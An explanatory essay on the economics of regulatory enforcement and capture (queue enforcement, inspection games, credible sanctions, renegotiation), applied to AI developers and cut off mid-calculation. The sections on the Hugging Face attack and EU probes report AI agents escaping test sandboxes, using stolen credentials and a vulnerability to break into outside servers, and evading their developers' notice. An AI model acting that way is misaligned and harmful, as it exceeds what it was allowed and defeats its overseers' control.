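A regulator that lacks the resources for a third investigation can instead announce the order in which it will punish violators. In Kleiman's example, the authority says it will punish Al if both men violate the rule. Al then complies, which leaves the authority free to punish Bob, so Bob complies too. Chassang and colleagues prove that, in theory, the capacity to collect from one person is enough to discipline any number. If every taxpayer knows his place in the queue, the first will settle because he is certain to face collection otherwise, the second will settle because he can work out that the first will, and so on.

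The chain weakens if some people can't pay. Suppose a fifth of taxpayers can't, and the authority can forcibly collect from 10% of the list. It then uses two collections on every ten people, so it runs out of capacity halfway down the list, and nobody in the bottom half has a reason to settle.

Chassang and colleagues point out that the chain can also break if the targets collude. They think this is unlikely among more than 13,000 anonymous households, but ten licensed firms know one another. Suppose the regulator announces that it will investigate firms 1 and 2 first, and all ten agree to breach. Firms 1 and 2 each gain 100 and lose 450, a combined net loss of 700. The other eight gain a total of 800 without risk, so they could compensate the first two in full and keep 100. With three investigations, the other seven would gain only 700, which is too little to cover the first three firms'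 combined net loss of 1,050.

Chassang and colleagues tested the queue in an online experiment with groups of ten players. Each player started with 100 points, owed 100, and could either settle or hold out and risk losing everything. The settlement amount was 89 points at the start of a round and rose to 91 after 45 seconds. The experimenter could collect from only one player per round.

| Enforcement | Share who settled |
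|---|---|
| At random among those who held out | 44% |
| In a known order | 51% |
| In a known order, with live updates on each player's place | 76% |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. People didn't reliably work through the chain of reasoning in their heads, but most settled when the screen showed that the players ahead had settled and their turn was coming.

The first row is also odd because almost half the players complied with a threat that was far too weak to justify it. With more than half holding out, a player who switched from settling to holding out would have lost about 15 points on average instead of paying about 90. Neither equilibrium describes this behaviour.

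The same team ran a field trial with 13,432 late payers of property tax in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima. The district could manage only about 400 garnishment orders a month, because taking money from someone's bank account requires lawyers and banks. For half a year in 2021, it handled one randomly chosen group as usual, sending legal warnings to most late payers and eventually garnishing those who owed the most. In the other group, it ranked people each week by how much it expected to collect from them and how likely they were to pay. It gave the top 400 a deadline, on average six weeks away, and moved new people into the top 400 as others paid.

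Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, report that the second group paid 9.2% more tax over five months, or 7.5% more after correcting for a few very large payments. The number of garnishments was almost the same, 533 against 531. The district then adopted a simpler version of the scheme.

This is good evidence that a fixed enforcement capacity secures more compliance when the authority concentrates it, but weaker evidence for the two equilibria. Jesús María normally collects most of its taxes eventually, and a gain of 8 or 9% doesn't look like a jump from mass defiance to mass compliance. The district also knew who owed what, whereas a regulator of AI developers may have to discover the breach first.

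Operation Ceasefire, a programme against gang killings, did aim for such a jump. In the mid-1990s the Boston police told the city's gangs that they would concentrate their resources on the first few gangs to commit a murder. The police's priorities then depend on who kills first, so no gang wants to start. Chassang and colleagues say that other cities copied the programme with varying success, but that the effects lasted where it worked.

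### When the regulator chooses whether to inspect

So far the regulator has used all the capacity it has, but it can also choose not to inspect. Suppose an inspection lowers the regulator's payoff by 10, and a breach it fails to catch lowers it by 40 through public harm and embarrassment. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
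| Firm breaches | −350, −10 | 100, −40 |
| Firm complies | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |

If the regulator always inspects, the firm complies. But then the inspections find nothing, so the regulator would rather stop and save the 10. Once it stops, the firm breaches, and the regulator wants to inspect again. In every cell, one side would do better by switching, so neither constant inspection nor constant compliance is stable.

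Game theorists call this the inspection game. In its only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The regulator inspects with probability 0.22, which makes the firm indifferent between breaching and complying (0.22 × 450 is about 100). The firm breaches with probability 0.25, which makes the regulator indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting (0.25 × 40 = 10).

In equilibrium, a harsher penalty reduces inspections but not breaches. If the firm stands to lose 900 instead of 450, the inspection rate falls to 0.11 but the breach rate stays at 0.25, because the breach rate depends only on the regulator's own costs and gains. Cutting the cost of an inspection from 10 to 5 would halve the breach rate. If the regulator instead gained 20 from each breach it caught, the breach rate would fall to one in six.

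*Understanding the Interaction between Cyclists' Traffic Violations and Enforcement Strategies* applies a similar model to cyclists and traffic police. In its simulations with fixed penalties, the rates of violation and enforcement rose and fell in cycles without settling. Higher penalties lowered the average rates of both, so the result that penalties don't affect violations depends on how a model defines each side's payoffs.

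A regulator does much better if it can commit to an inspection rate in advance. If a statute obliges it to inspect each firm with a probability of one-quarter every year, the firm complies and the regulator spends 2.5 a year on average. In the inspection game, inspections and missed breaches together cost it 10. But a regulator bound in this way must keep paying for inspections that find nothing, and the finance ministry will eventually question the expense.

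### Why firms comply when fines are rare and small

Firms seem to comply more than these models predict. Inspections are often infrequent, regulators often let breaches go with a warning, and the fines they impose tend to be small. The puzzle is named after the economist Winston Harrington, who proposed a solution in 1988.

Strong enforcement may explain why firms comply even where fines are rare, because a threat that makes every firm comply never has to be carried out. This explanation works less well where fines are small, unless the firm has something larger to lose, such as its licence.

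Harrington's own explanation applies even to firms without a licence. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, describe it as a model in which two groups of firms face different inspection rates and fines. A firm moves between the groups according to what inspectors find.

In a simple example, compliance costs a firm 10 a year, and the regulator divides firms into a trusted group and a watched group. Each year it inspects one in ten trusted firms and moves any it catches violating the rule to the watched group, without a fine. It inspects one in five watched firms, fines violators 30, and moves those that pass back to the trusted group. The expected fine in the watched group is 6 a year, less than the cost of complying, so by Becker's condition no firm should ever comply.

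But a watched firm that complies also has a chance of returning to the trusted group, where it can breach cheaply. With a discount factor of 0.9, being in the trusted group is worth about 27 more than being in the watched group. Complying gives the firm a one-in-five chance of moving there next year, which is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 27, or about 4.9. Adding the expected fine of 6 that the firm avoids gives 10.9, just more than the cost of complying. So watched firms comply and trusted firms don't. In the long run a third of the firms are in the watched group, so a third comply at any time, and the regulator never collects a fine. If firms considered only the current year, it would take a fine of 50 to make watched firms comply, but here about 26 is enough.

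The model explains a fair amount of compliance without fines, but not near-universal compliance, because its trusted firms break the rule every year. Cason and Gangadharan tested it in a laboratory, with participants who moved between two such groups. Compliance didn't change as sharply as the model predicts. They could account for the gap with a simple model of bounded rationality, in which people don't always find their best move.

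People may also comply because they misjudge the risk. In Lima, a legal warning raised payments about as much as a place in the top 400 did, even though the district could send several thousand warnings a month and carry out only about 400 garnishments. Kapon and colleagues infer that taxpayers may not be responding to the true odds. They also cite the tax economist James Alm, who warns that if people overestimate enforcement, telling them the facts may reduce compliance. A regulator can't rely on this mistake for long with companies that employ lawyers and talk to one another.

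Some people also comply because they would feel guilty if they didn't. *What Deters Crime?* describes a survey on tax evasion, theft and drunk driving that asked people how likely and severe they thought various sanctions would be, including their own guilt. Both legal sanctions and guilt deterred all three offences. Researchers disagree about how the two combine. In an Australian sample, tax penalties deterred only people with weak moral objections to evasion, but some researchers argue that the two effects add up. These findings come from individuals answering questions about themselves, and a board of directors may behave differently.

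### Reputation, impatience and the people who decide

A firm could add the loss of its reputation to the 450, but it would struggle to estimate that loss. A newspaper story can damage a firm's reputation without any investigation, so the regulator's detection rate understates the risk. The loss also depends on whether other firms comply. If one developer out of ten skips its safety tests, customers can move to the other nine, but they have nowhere better to go if all ten skip them. Reputation therefore strengthens compliance where firms already comply and adds little where they don't.

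Expected values also assume that the firm weighs distant and improbable losses correctly. Kleiman argues that many offenders don't, because they care too much about the immediate future and prefer to gamble when every option looks like a loss. This would explain why quick and certain punishments deter more than severe ones. He is writing about street crime, and a large company is probably more patient. But even a rational firm discounts a penalty that arrives five years late, and founders whose company is about to lose a race may well prefer a gamble to certain defeat.

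Finally, a firm's decisions are made by its managers, whose gains and losses can be very different from the firm's. Suppose an executive receives a bonus of 2 if a model comes out on time and expects to leave before any investigation ends. The possible loss of the firm's licence hardly concerns her, so she may break the rule even when this is bad for the firm.

Personal liability can change her decision in the other direction. Suppose all ten firms are in breach and the regulator can investigate two, so her firm expects to gain 100 and lose 90. If she earns 3 a year and a detected breach would bar her from the industry for good, she has 27 at stake. With a one-in-five chance of detection, her expected loss is 5.4, which is more than her bonus, so she refuses to sign the release even though the firm would come out 10 ahead. But the firm could raise her bonus by 3.5 to cover the risk and still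 profit. Personal liability is therefore a weak deterrent unless the law stops firms from compensating managers for this risk, or the penalty is something like prison, for which few managers would accept payment.

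## When does an authority carry out its threat after a breach?

The licence example assumed that a regulator takes away a firm's licence when it catches the firm breaking the rules. But the regulator may not want to do this, because the threat has already failed to prevent the breach. Withdrawing the licence would shut down a service that people use and put employees out of work, and it might deprive the government of something it considers a strategic asset. A credible sanction is one that the authority will still want to impose after a breach.

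Let q be the probability that the regulator, having caught the firm, really withdraws the licence. The firm gains 100 from a breach and loses 450 if the licence goes, so it complies when

p × q × 450 ≥ 100.

At a detection rate of 0.25, a firm that is sure it will lose its licence if caught expects a breach to lose it 112.5, so it complies. It stops complying once q, the probability that it loses its licence if caught, falls below 100 / 112.5, or about 0.89. A one-in-eight chance of a reprieve is therefore enough to make the breach worthwhile.

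| Detection rate | Lowest probability of withdrawal that deters the firm |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.22 |

A regulator with a reputation for leniency can compensate by inspecting more, but if firms think it withdraws fewer than 22% of the licences it should, no amount of inspection will deter them.

Having a lesser penalty in reserve helps. Suppose the regulator fines the firm 200 whenever it decides against withdrawal. At a detection rate of 0.25, q then needs to be only 0.8. A fine of 400 would deter the firm on its own, if the statute allowed it and the firm could pay.

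### What the authority has to lose

The value of q depends on what the authority expects to follow from each choice. Suppose withdrawing the licence costs the public 200 in lost service. If the regulator relents, the firm learns that the threat is empty and breaches every year from then on, and each breach costs the public 40. A regulator with a discount factor of 0.9 puts the cost of those future breaches at 0.9 × 40 / (1 − 0.9) = 360, so it withdraws the licence. A minister who will leave office in three years may count only three years of breaches:

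40 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 98.

The regulator relents, but if ten firms are watching and would all breach after a reprieve, the loss over the same three years is 976, so she withdraws the licence.

Reputation therefore makes a threat credible when an authority deals with many firms, but much less so when it deals with one or two. In a concentrated industry, customers who lose one supplier have few others to turn to, which also protects firms by raising the cost of withdrawal above 200. A firm can raise that cost deliberately, for example by selling to hospitals and ministries or spreading its offices over many constituencies.

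The reputational argument depends on other firms reading a reprieve as a sign of general weakness. If they instead accept that the case was exceptional, relenting once does less damage to the authority's reputation, but it also gives every firm a reason to become an exception.

### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied a similar problem in state-owned firms. He observed that loss-making firms in socialist economies seldom went bankrupt, because the state covered their losses with subsidies, cheap credit or higher prices. He called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expected a rescue had little reason to avoid losses.

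A government may not carry out a threat to cut off funding because it doesn't like unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin accept that such political pressures matter, but in *Credit and efficiency in centralized and decentralized economies* (1995) they show that a lender who cares only about money can also fail to carry out the threat. In their model, entrepreneurs bring projects to a bank that can't tell good ones from poor ones. A good project needs one unit of capital and pays off quickly, whereas a poor one needs a second unit before it pays anything. An entrepreneur with a poor project benefits if it is finished, even if the bank loses money, so he will start it if he expects the second loan.

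Suppose a finished poor project pays 3 if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. The bank can raise the probability of success, s, by supervising the project, at a cost of 1.8s². Its best choice is s = 5/6, which gives it

5/6 × 3 − 1.8 × (5/6)² = 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25.

A poor project takes 2 units of capital and returns 1.25, so the bank would never knowingly start one. But the bank finds out that a project is poor only after it has lent the first unit. Stopping then would lose 1 unit, while lending the second would bring the total loss down to 0.75, so the bank lends again, and entrepreneurs keep bringing it poor projects.

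Dewatripont and Maskin regard this softness as normal and ask what can harden the constraint. They propose dividing the money among smaller lenders. If each bank has only one unit, the first bank needs a second bank to finance the rest of the project. The first bank still does the supervising but must share the proceeds, so it supervises less. The second bank does best with an equal split, which leaves the first with only 1.5 from a success. The first bank then lowers s to about 0.42, and the second can expect to get back about 0.63 of the 1 it lends. The second bank therefore refuses to lend, the project stops, and entrepreneurs who foresee this don't start poor projects.

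*Credit and efficiency* also concludes that the decentralised lending behind this discipline puts too much weight on short-term returns, because small banks turn away slow but worthwhile projects.

A regulator can be in the same position as the large bank. The public might have been better off if a careless firm had never received a licence, but once people depend on the firm, closing it is worse than keeping it open. Spreading power among several authorities could help here too. If a national regulator, a state prosecutor and a foreign government can each impose a penalty, a firm that persuades one of them to relent still faces the other two. The parallel is loose. Dewatripont and Maskin's second bank refuses to lend because it wouldn't profit, while a second regulator may be just as reluctant to close the firm as the first. Authorities that can't be persuaded to relent will also sometimes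 close a firm that was worth saving.

### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

Even when a regulator is ready to withdraw a firm's licence, the firm may first propose a deal that leaves both of them better off. Game theorists call an equilibrium renegotiation-proof if it survives such offers. Under one common definition, an equilibrium of a repeated game is renegotiation-proof if the behaviour it prescribes after one history is never worse for every player than the behaviour it prescribes after another.

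Under one plan, the firm complies, and the regulator closes it for good if it commits a breach. If closure hurts the public as well as the firm, then after a breach both sides would be better off if the regulator overlooked it and the firm went back to complying. The firm can foresee this, so the plan fails the test.

In the licence example, withdrawal costs the firm 450 and the public 200, so the two sides save 650 by avoiding withdrawal. Suppose they split the saving equally, and the regulator would withdraw the licence if the talks failed. Each side is then 325 better off than under withdrawal, so the firm keeps its licence and pays 125. A detected breach now costs the firm 125 instead of 450, and the regulator would have to detect 80% of breaches to deter it.

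| Cost of withdrawal to the public | Payment the firm agrees to | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 125 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 75 | No rate is enough |
| 450 | 0 | No rate is enough |

The more the public depends on the firm, the less the firm pays for its breach.

A fine doesn't have this weakness, because the treasury gains whatever the firm loses, so the two sides together save nothing by cancelling it. A fine of 400 can therefore deter better than the loss of a licence worth 450. If the firm can't pay 400 at once, the regulator can collect money over time. A firm that hands over 40 of its annual profit of 50 for ten years, starting next year, loses about 234 in present value. That is about half of what the licence is worth, but the public keeps the service and receives the money, so the regulator has good reason to enforce the payments. The regulator could also require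 the firm to pay for inspectors on its premises, or to delay its next product until the product passes a test.

Renegotiation-proofness is a demanding test, and in practice punishments that fail it are sometimes carried out anyway. Negotiations can break down. A court may have to approve the deal, and competitors who obeyed the rule will probably object to it. If nine other firms are watching, the regulator is also less willing to settle, because a lenient settlement would invite more breaches. A regulator that repeatedly deals with one firm in private has none of these obstacles to settling.

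### Concessions in Latin America

Public concessions test these ideas. In a concession, a government gives a private company the right to run a service such as a water network or toll road for a number of years, usually in return for investment. If the company later asks for higher charges or lighter obligations, the government can insist on the contract. But if the company then walks away, someone else has to keep the service running, so the government often bargains.

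In *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America*, Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2008) modelled renegotiation as a result of governments enforcing contracts imperfectly, and then examined 307 water and transport concessions awarded between 1989 and 2000. They describe the rate of renegotiation as high enough to raise serious doubts about whether concessions are a workable way to attract private investment in developing countries.

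Expected renegotiation also affects who wins the contract. Suppose a company with costs of 100 a year believes that the government will agree to pay it 110 after two years. It can bid 90, lose 10 a year for the first two years, and earn 10 a year for the rest of a twenty-year contract. A more efficient rival that needs 95 and intends to honour its bid loses the auction. Soft enforcement can thus favour skill at renegotiating over skill at running water networks.

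Governments sometimes reopen contracts too. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2006), in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, used the same sample to study these renegotiations. Some leave both sides better off, for example when demand has turned out very differently from the forecast. Others only shift money from the company to the government. A government's threat to rewrite the contract can therefore do harm, as a company's can, because a company that fears losing money this way will invest less or demand better terms at the start.

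In both studies, it mattered whether a regulator was already in place when the government awarded the concession. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* reports that this finding and the fragility of price caps held for both company-led and government-led renegotiation. A price cap limits what the company may charge even if its costs rise, so an unexpected rise soon gives it a reason to ask for new terms.

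In theory, a regulator that exists before the contract plausibly helps because it can check whether a bid is realistic and has a reputation to protect across many contracts, whereas a ministry that negotiates a single concession mainly wants to avoid a crisis. But governments that set up a regulator first may also be better at enforcing contracts in other ways, so a country can't assume it would get the same benefit just by creating an agency. The findings also come from water and transport, where the investments can't be moved. An AI developer can move much more of its business elsewhere, which probably gives it more bargaining power in any renegotiation.

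### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, authorities in California and Brussels had their first major test of whether they would act against a leading AI developer. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 and a more capable, unreleased model in an isolated environment. AI agents running on these models escaped to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI has said its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into the servers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later.

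Neither California nor the European Union requires a licence to train such a model, so the authorities had none to revoke. They had to rely on fines, court orders and, in the EU, the power to restrict a model's access to the market.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. No court had ruled on his allegations when the suit was first reported, and OpenAI disputes his account of its conduct.

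The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two legal grounds in its caption. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and failed to follow its internal policies. The other ground is public nuisance, an old doctrine covering conduct that endangers a whole community. The caption doesn't mention SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state may still be able to raise a breach of SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that are unlawful under other statutes.

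Bonta mainly claims that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks.

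Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, restore money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

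If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted each person who relied on a misleading statement as a violation, a million such people would bring the penalties to $2.5 billion for each defendant. Surrendering profits could also be expensive, but a court would first have to decide which profits came from unsafe testing, which would be hard because OpenAI doesn't sell its tests.

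Punishing OpenAI could cost California a lot of money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all venture capital in the United States. Half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. On a simple reading of the theory, California should have been reluctant to act.

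California sued anyway, probably for two reasons. First, Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so Bonta can gain politically from a popular suit while others worry about the budget. This resembles Dewatripont and Maskin's division of money among lenders, in that the person who decides on the punishment doesn't bear most of its cost. Second, Bonta chose remedies that California would want even after the breach. Better monitoring makes the next attack less likely, penalties bring in money, and neither requires OpenAI to close or leave the state.

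These remedies are more credible threats than withdrawing a licence, but they may not deter much. A court order to build a secure testing environment mostly makes OpenAI pay for something it should have had before the attack. If that is the worst outcome, another developer could reasonably wait for its own court order before spending the money.

### The evidence is in the firm's hands

An authority that wants to punish a breach also has to prove it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a company spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the suit appeared to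 single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can publish a lot about one incident and little about the others. The figure of more than 80 that Bonta has used prominently against OpenAI came from OpenAI itself, so another developer may conclude that it is safer not to count.

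Suppose a developer has had ten incidents, and the authority will fine it 20 for each one the authority can prove. The developer pays 200 if it hands over its records, but only 40 if it withholds them, because the authority can prove just two incidents from public sources. Disclosure is therefore worthwhile only if the penalty for withholding exceeds 160 and the authority is willing to impose it. A suit that includes obstruction among its complaints is a step towards imposing such a penalty. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, which gives employees a way to supply what the company withholds.

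### The European Commission's first months

On 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

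Three per cent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' revenue. A fine of that size would not deter a developer that expects to make more than that in extra profit from an early release, even if it were certain to pay. Restricting market access is a far heavier penalty, and the closest thing the Commission has to withdrawing a licence. But it would be much harder to carry out, because European businesses that had built their products on the model would lose access too.

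The Commission began by requesting information. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, made the first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the office had asked how the largest companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models once on the market. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office then sent specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests.

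Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This is a problem for any regime that relies on reporting, since a company can't report an escape it hasn't noticed. If the law penalises a company only for incidents it knows about, the company also has an incentive not to look closely for them.

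In early December the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* dates those replies to 24 November and notes that the Commission had imposed no penalty.

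The Commission may not be able to impose a penalty, because the AI Act exempts some research and development that takes place before a product reaches the market, and the attacks happened during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting round this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Such legal doubt lowers q just as reluctance does. Suppose a penalty has to pass three stages: the Commission opens proceedings, it finds a breach, and its decision survives an appeal. If each stage has a probability of 0.8, the penalty follows only about half the time. The licence example needs a q of 0.89 at a detection rate of 0.25, which would require a probability of about 0.96 at each stage.

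The Commission's four months of questions could reflect either care or reluctance to punish. Virkkunen described requests for information as always the first step, and a careful authority would want the facts before accusing anyone, but an authority looking for a way out would also begin with questions. The decision on formal proceedings will be stronger evidence than the Commission's conduct up to early December, because only then does it have to accept some of the drawbacks of punishing.

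Enforcement could also do harm outside AI. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg reports that the probes could increase tensions with the United States. If Washington responded with trade measures, they would hurt European exporters with no connection to AI, who would complain to the governments whose support the Commission needs. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil-society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, which would make it harder for the Commission to back down quietly.

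## When does it pay a firm to change the rule instead of obeying it?

A firm that obeys a rule may still try to get rid of it. In the licence example, the firm gains 100 from a year's breach and risks a licence worth 450. If the regulator detects a quarter of breaches and always withdraws the licence, a breach loses the firm 12.5 on average, so it complies. But complying means giving up 100 every year. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent repeal from next year would be worth

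0.9 × 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 900.

Suppose repealing a rule is worth 900 to a firm, and a lobbying campaign that costs 60 has a one-in-ten chance of getting it repealed. The campaign's expected gain is 0.1 × 900 − 60 = 30.

| What the firm does | Expected gain compared with obeying quietly |
|---|---|
| Obeys | 0 |
| Defies the rule for a year | −12.5 |
| Obeys and campaigns for repeal | 30 |

The campaign pays if its chance of success is above 60/900, or one in fifteen. If it fails, the firm can try again next year, so the rule survives only if its defenders win every time. A rule that faces one such campaign a year has about a one-in-three chance of lasting ten years.

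Heavier penalties don't deter a firm from lobbying for repeal, because lobbying is legal. Better detection can make repeal more attractive, because a firm that can't get away with breaking a rule gains more from removing it. If the regulator caught only one breach in ten, the firm would breach every year and already get much of the benefit of repeal, so repeal would be worth about 640 to it instead of 900.

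The figure of 900 may be too high, though. A firm that defies a testing rule gets ahead of rivals who wait for their test results, but repeal frees those rivals too. If 70 of the 100 comes from being first, repeal is worth only 270, and a one-in-ten chance of it doesn't cover the cost of the campaign. And since repeal helps all ten firms, each would like the others to pay for the campaign.

### What an industry can buy

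In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can give an industry money, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Firms often prefer control over entry to cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. For example, Stigler reported that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

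Political parties give industries these favours in exchange for votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. The public loses more than the industry gains, but each voter loses too little for it to be worth finding out about the loss. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small groups organise more easily than large ones. A legislator who refuses ten large industries can expect all ten to work for her opponent at the next election.

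Stigler's best evidence comes from weight limits on trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where trains made longer journeys that trucks couldn't yet match, and where the roads were better. His tests on occupational licensing gave weaker results, with more than half of the estimates statistically insignificant.

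Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why an industry seldom gets everything it wants. In his model, a politician needs support from both firms and consumers. She lets the price rise above the competitive level but keeps it below the monopoly price, because the last increase before that point would add almost nothing to profits and still lose her votes from consumers.

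The same reasoning applies to a testing rule. Suppose the law requires twelve weeks of tests. For each week a legislator removes, she gains 9 units of support from the industry, but she loses 2 units to public anger for the first week, 4 for the second, 6 for the third and so on. She removes four weeks and stops, because she would lose 10 units for the fifth. If an accident doubles the public's anger, she removes only two. On this view, firms will mostly get weaker rules, and they will get smaller concessions after a scandal.

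A firm may also want to keep a rule or make it stricter. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Peltzman's later point that even worthwhile safety rules can reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford the trials that the Food and Drug Administration requires far more easily than small ones can, and the costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of business.

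Stigler's claim that regulation "as a rule" belongs to the industry is too strong, as ProMarket argues in a retrospective. It fits badly with the American reforms of 1887 to 1917, when the public and populist politicians pushed for regulation of railways, meat and medicines.

### When a larger fine stops deterring

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) explain those reforms differently in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*. Before the reforms, Americans relied mainly on courts to make companies pay for the harm they did, and the courts often failed. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing. Companies hired better lawyers, delayed trials for years and bribed judges. When Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought over the Erie railroad, Gould won in the New York legislature by bribing more legislators with larger sums.

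In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a firm can make trouble for an official who wants to punish it, for instance by complaining to his superiors or funding his political opponents. The official gives way once the trouble outweighs what he gains from enforcing the law. Causing that much trouble costs the firm an amount X. A firm that faces a fine above X pays X instead, so raising the fine further adds no deterrence. If the firm in the licence example could save its licence for 60 after a breach was detected, a one-in-four chance of detection would cost it 15 on average, against a gain of 100. The average cost would still be 15 if the licence were worth twice as much.

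The model also compares types of law. Suppose a safety measure costs a firm 10 and cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. If the measure is missing, inspectors notice half the time.

| When the firm pays | Smallest fine that deters |
|---|---|
| After any accident | 10 / (0.10 − 0.05) = 200 |
| After an accident, if it had skipped the measure | 10 / 0.10 = 100 |
| Whenever an inspector finds the measure missing | 10 / 0.5 = 20 |

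If X is 60, the firm will subvert either of the first two laws, and only inspection works. If X is 15, the firm will subvert inspection too, and Glaeser and Shleifer think it may then be better to have no rule than one that firms spend money on evading. If the firm grows to ten times its size, the measure costs 100 and the inspector's fine has to be 200, but X may still be 60. A firm can therefore grow until it is cheaper to subvert the law than to obey it. Glaeser and Shleifer use this to explain why courts that had coped with small workshops failed with railways.

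Glaeser and Shleifer write that the firm pays X before it knows whether it will face a fine, but their model's thresholds hold only if it pays after the authorities catch it. A firm that had to pay in advance would compare X with the cost of the measure, and inspection would be no harder to subvert than the second law in the table. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues, in reply to Shleifer's work, that private parties can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither is better in general.

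The argument about size is probably the most relevant to AI developers. A fine set as a percentage of turnover grows with the company, while the cost of a good lobbying operation grows much more slowly.

### What slows a change in the rules

A campaign is less likely to succeed if someone organises against it. Stigler noticed that veterinarians obtained licensing later in states with many livestock farmers, who are their customers. If an opposing campaign cuts the chance of repeal in the licence example from one in ten to one in twenty, the expected gain falls to 45, which is less than the 60 the campaign would cost, so the firm does not campaign.

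A firm's chance of repealing a rule also depends on procedure. If a repeal has to pass two chambers and avoid a president's veto, and the campaign has a 46% chance at each stage, it succeeds about one time in ten. But the same stages also make it harder to pass a new rule, so they protect whatever is already in place, including the absence of a rule.

Reforms can also fail because people don't know whether they would gain, as Shepsle observed of senators deciding whether to end the filibuster. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that a majority can vote against a reform that would benefit a majority. In their example, a reform would give 51 voters $5 each and take $1 each from the other 49. Of the winners, 49 know who they are. The remaining 51 voters know only that two of them will win and 49 will lose, so each expects

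(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −0.76,

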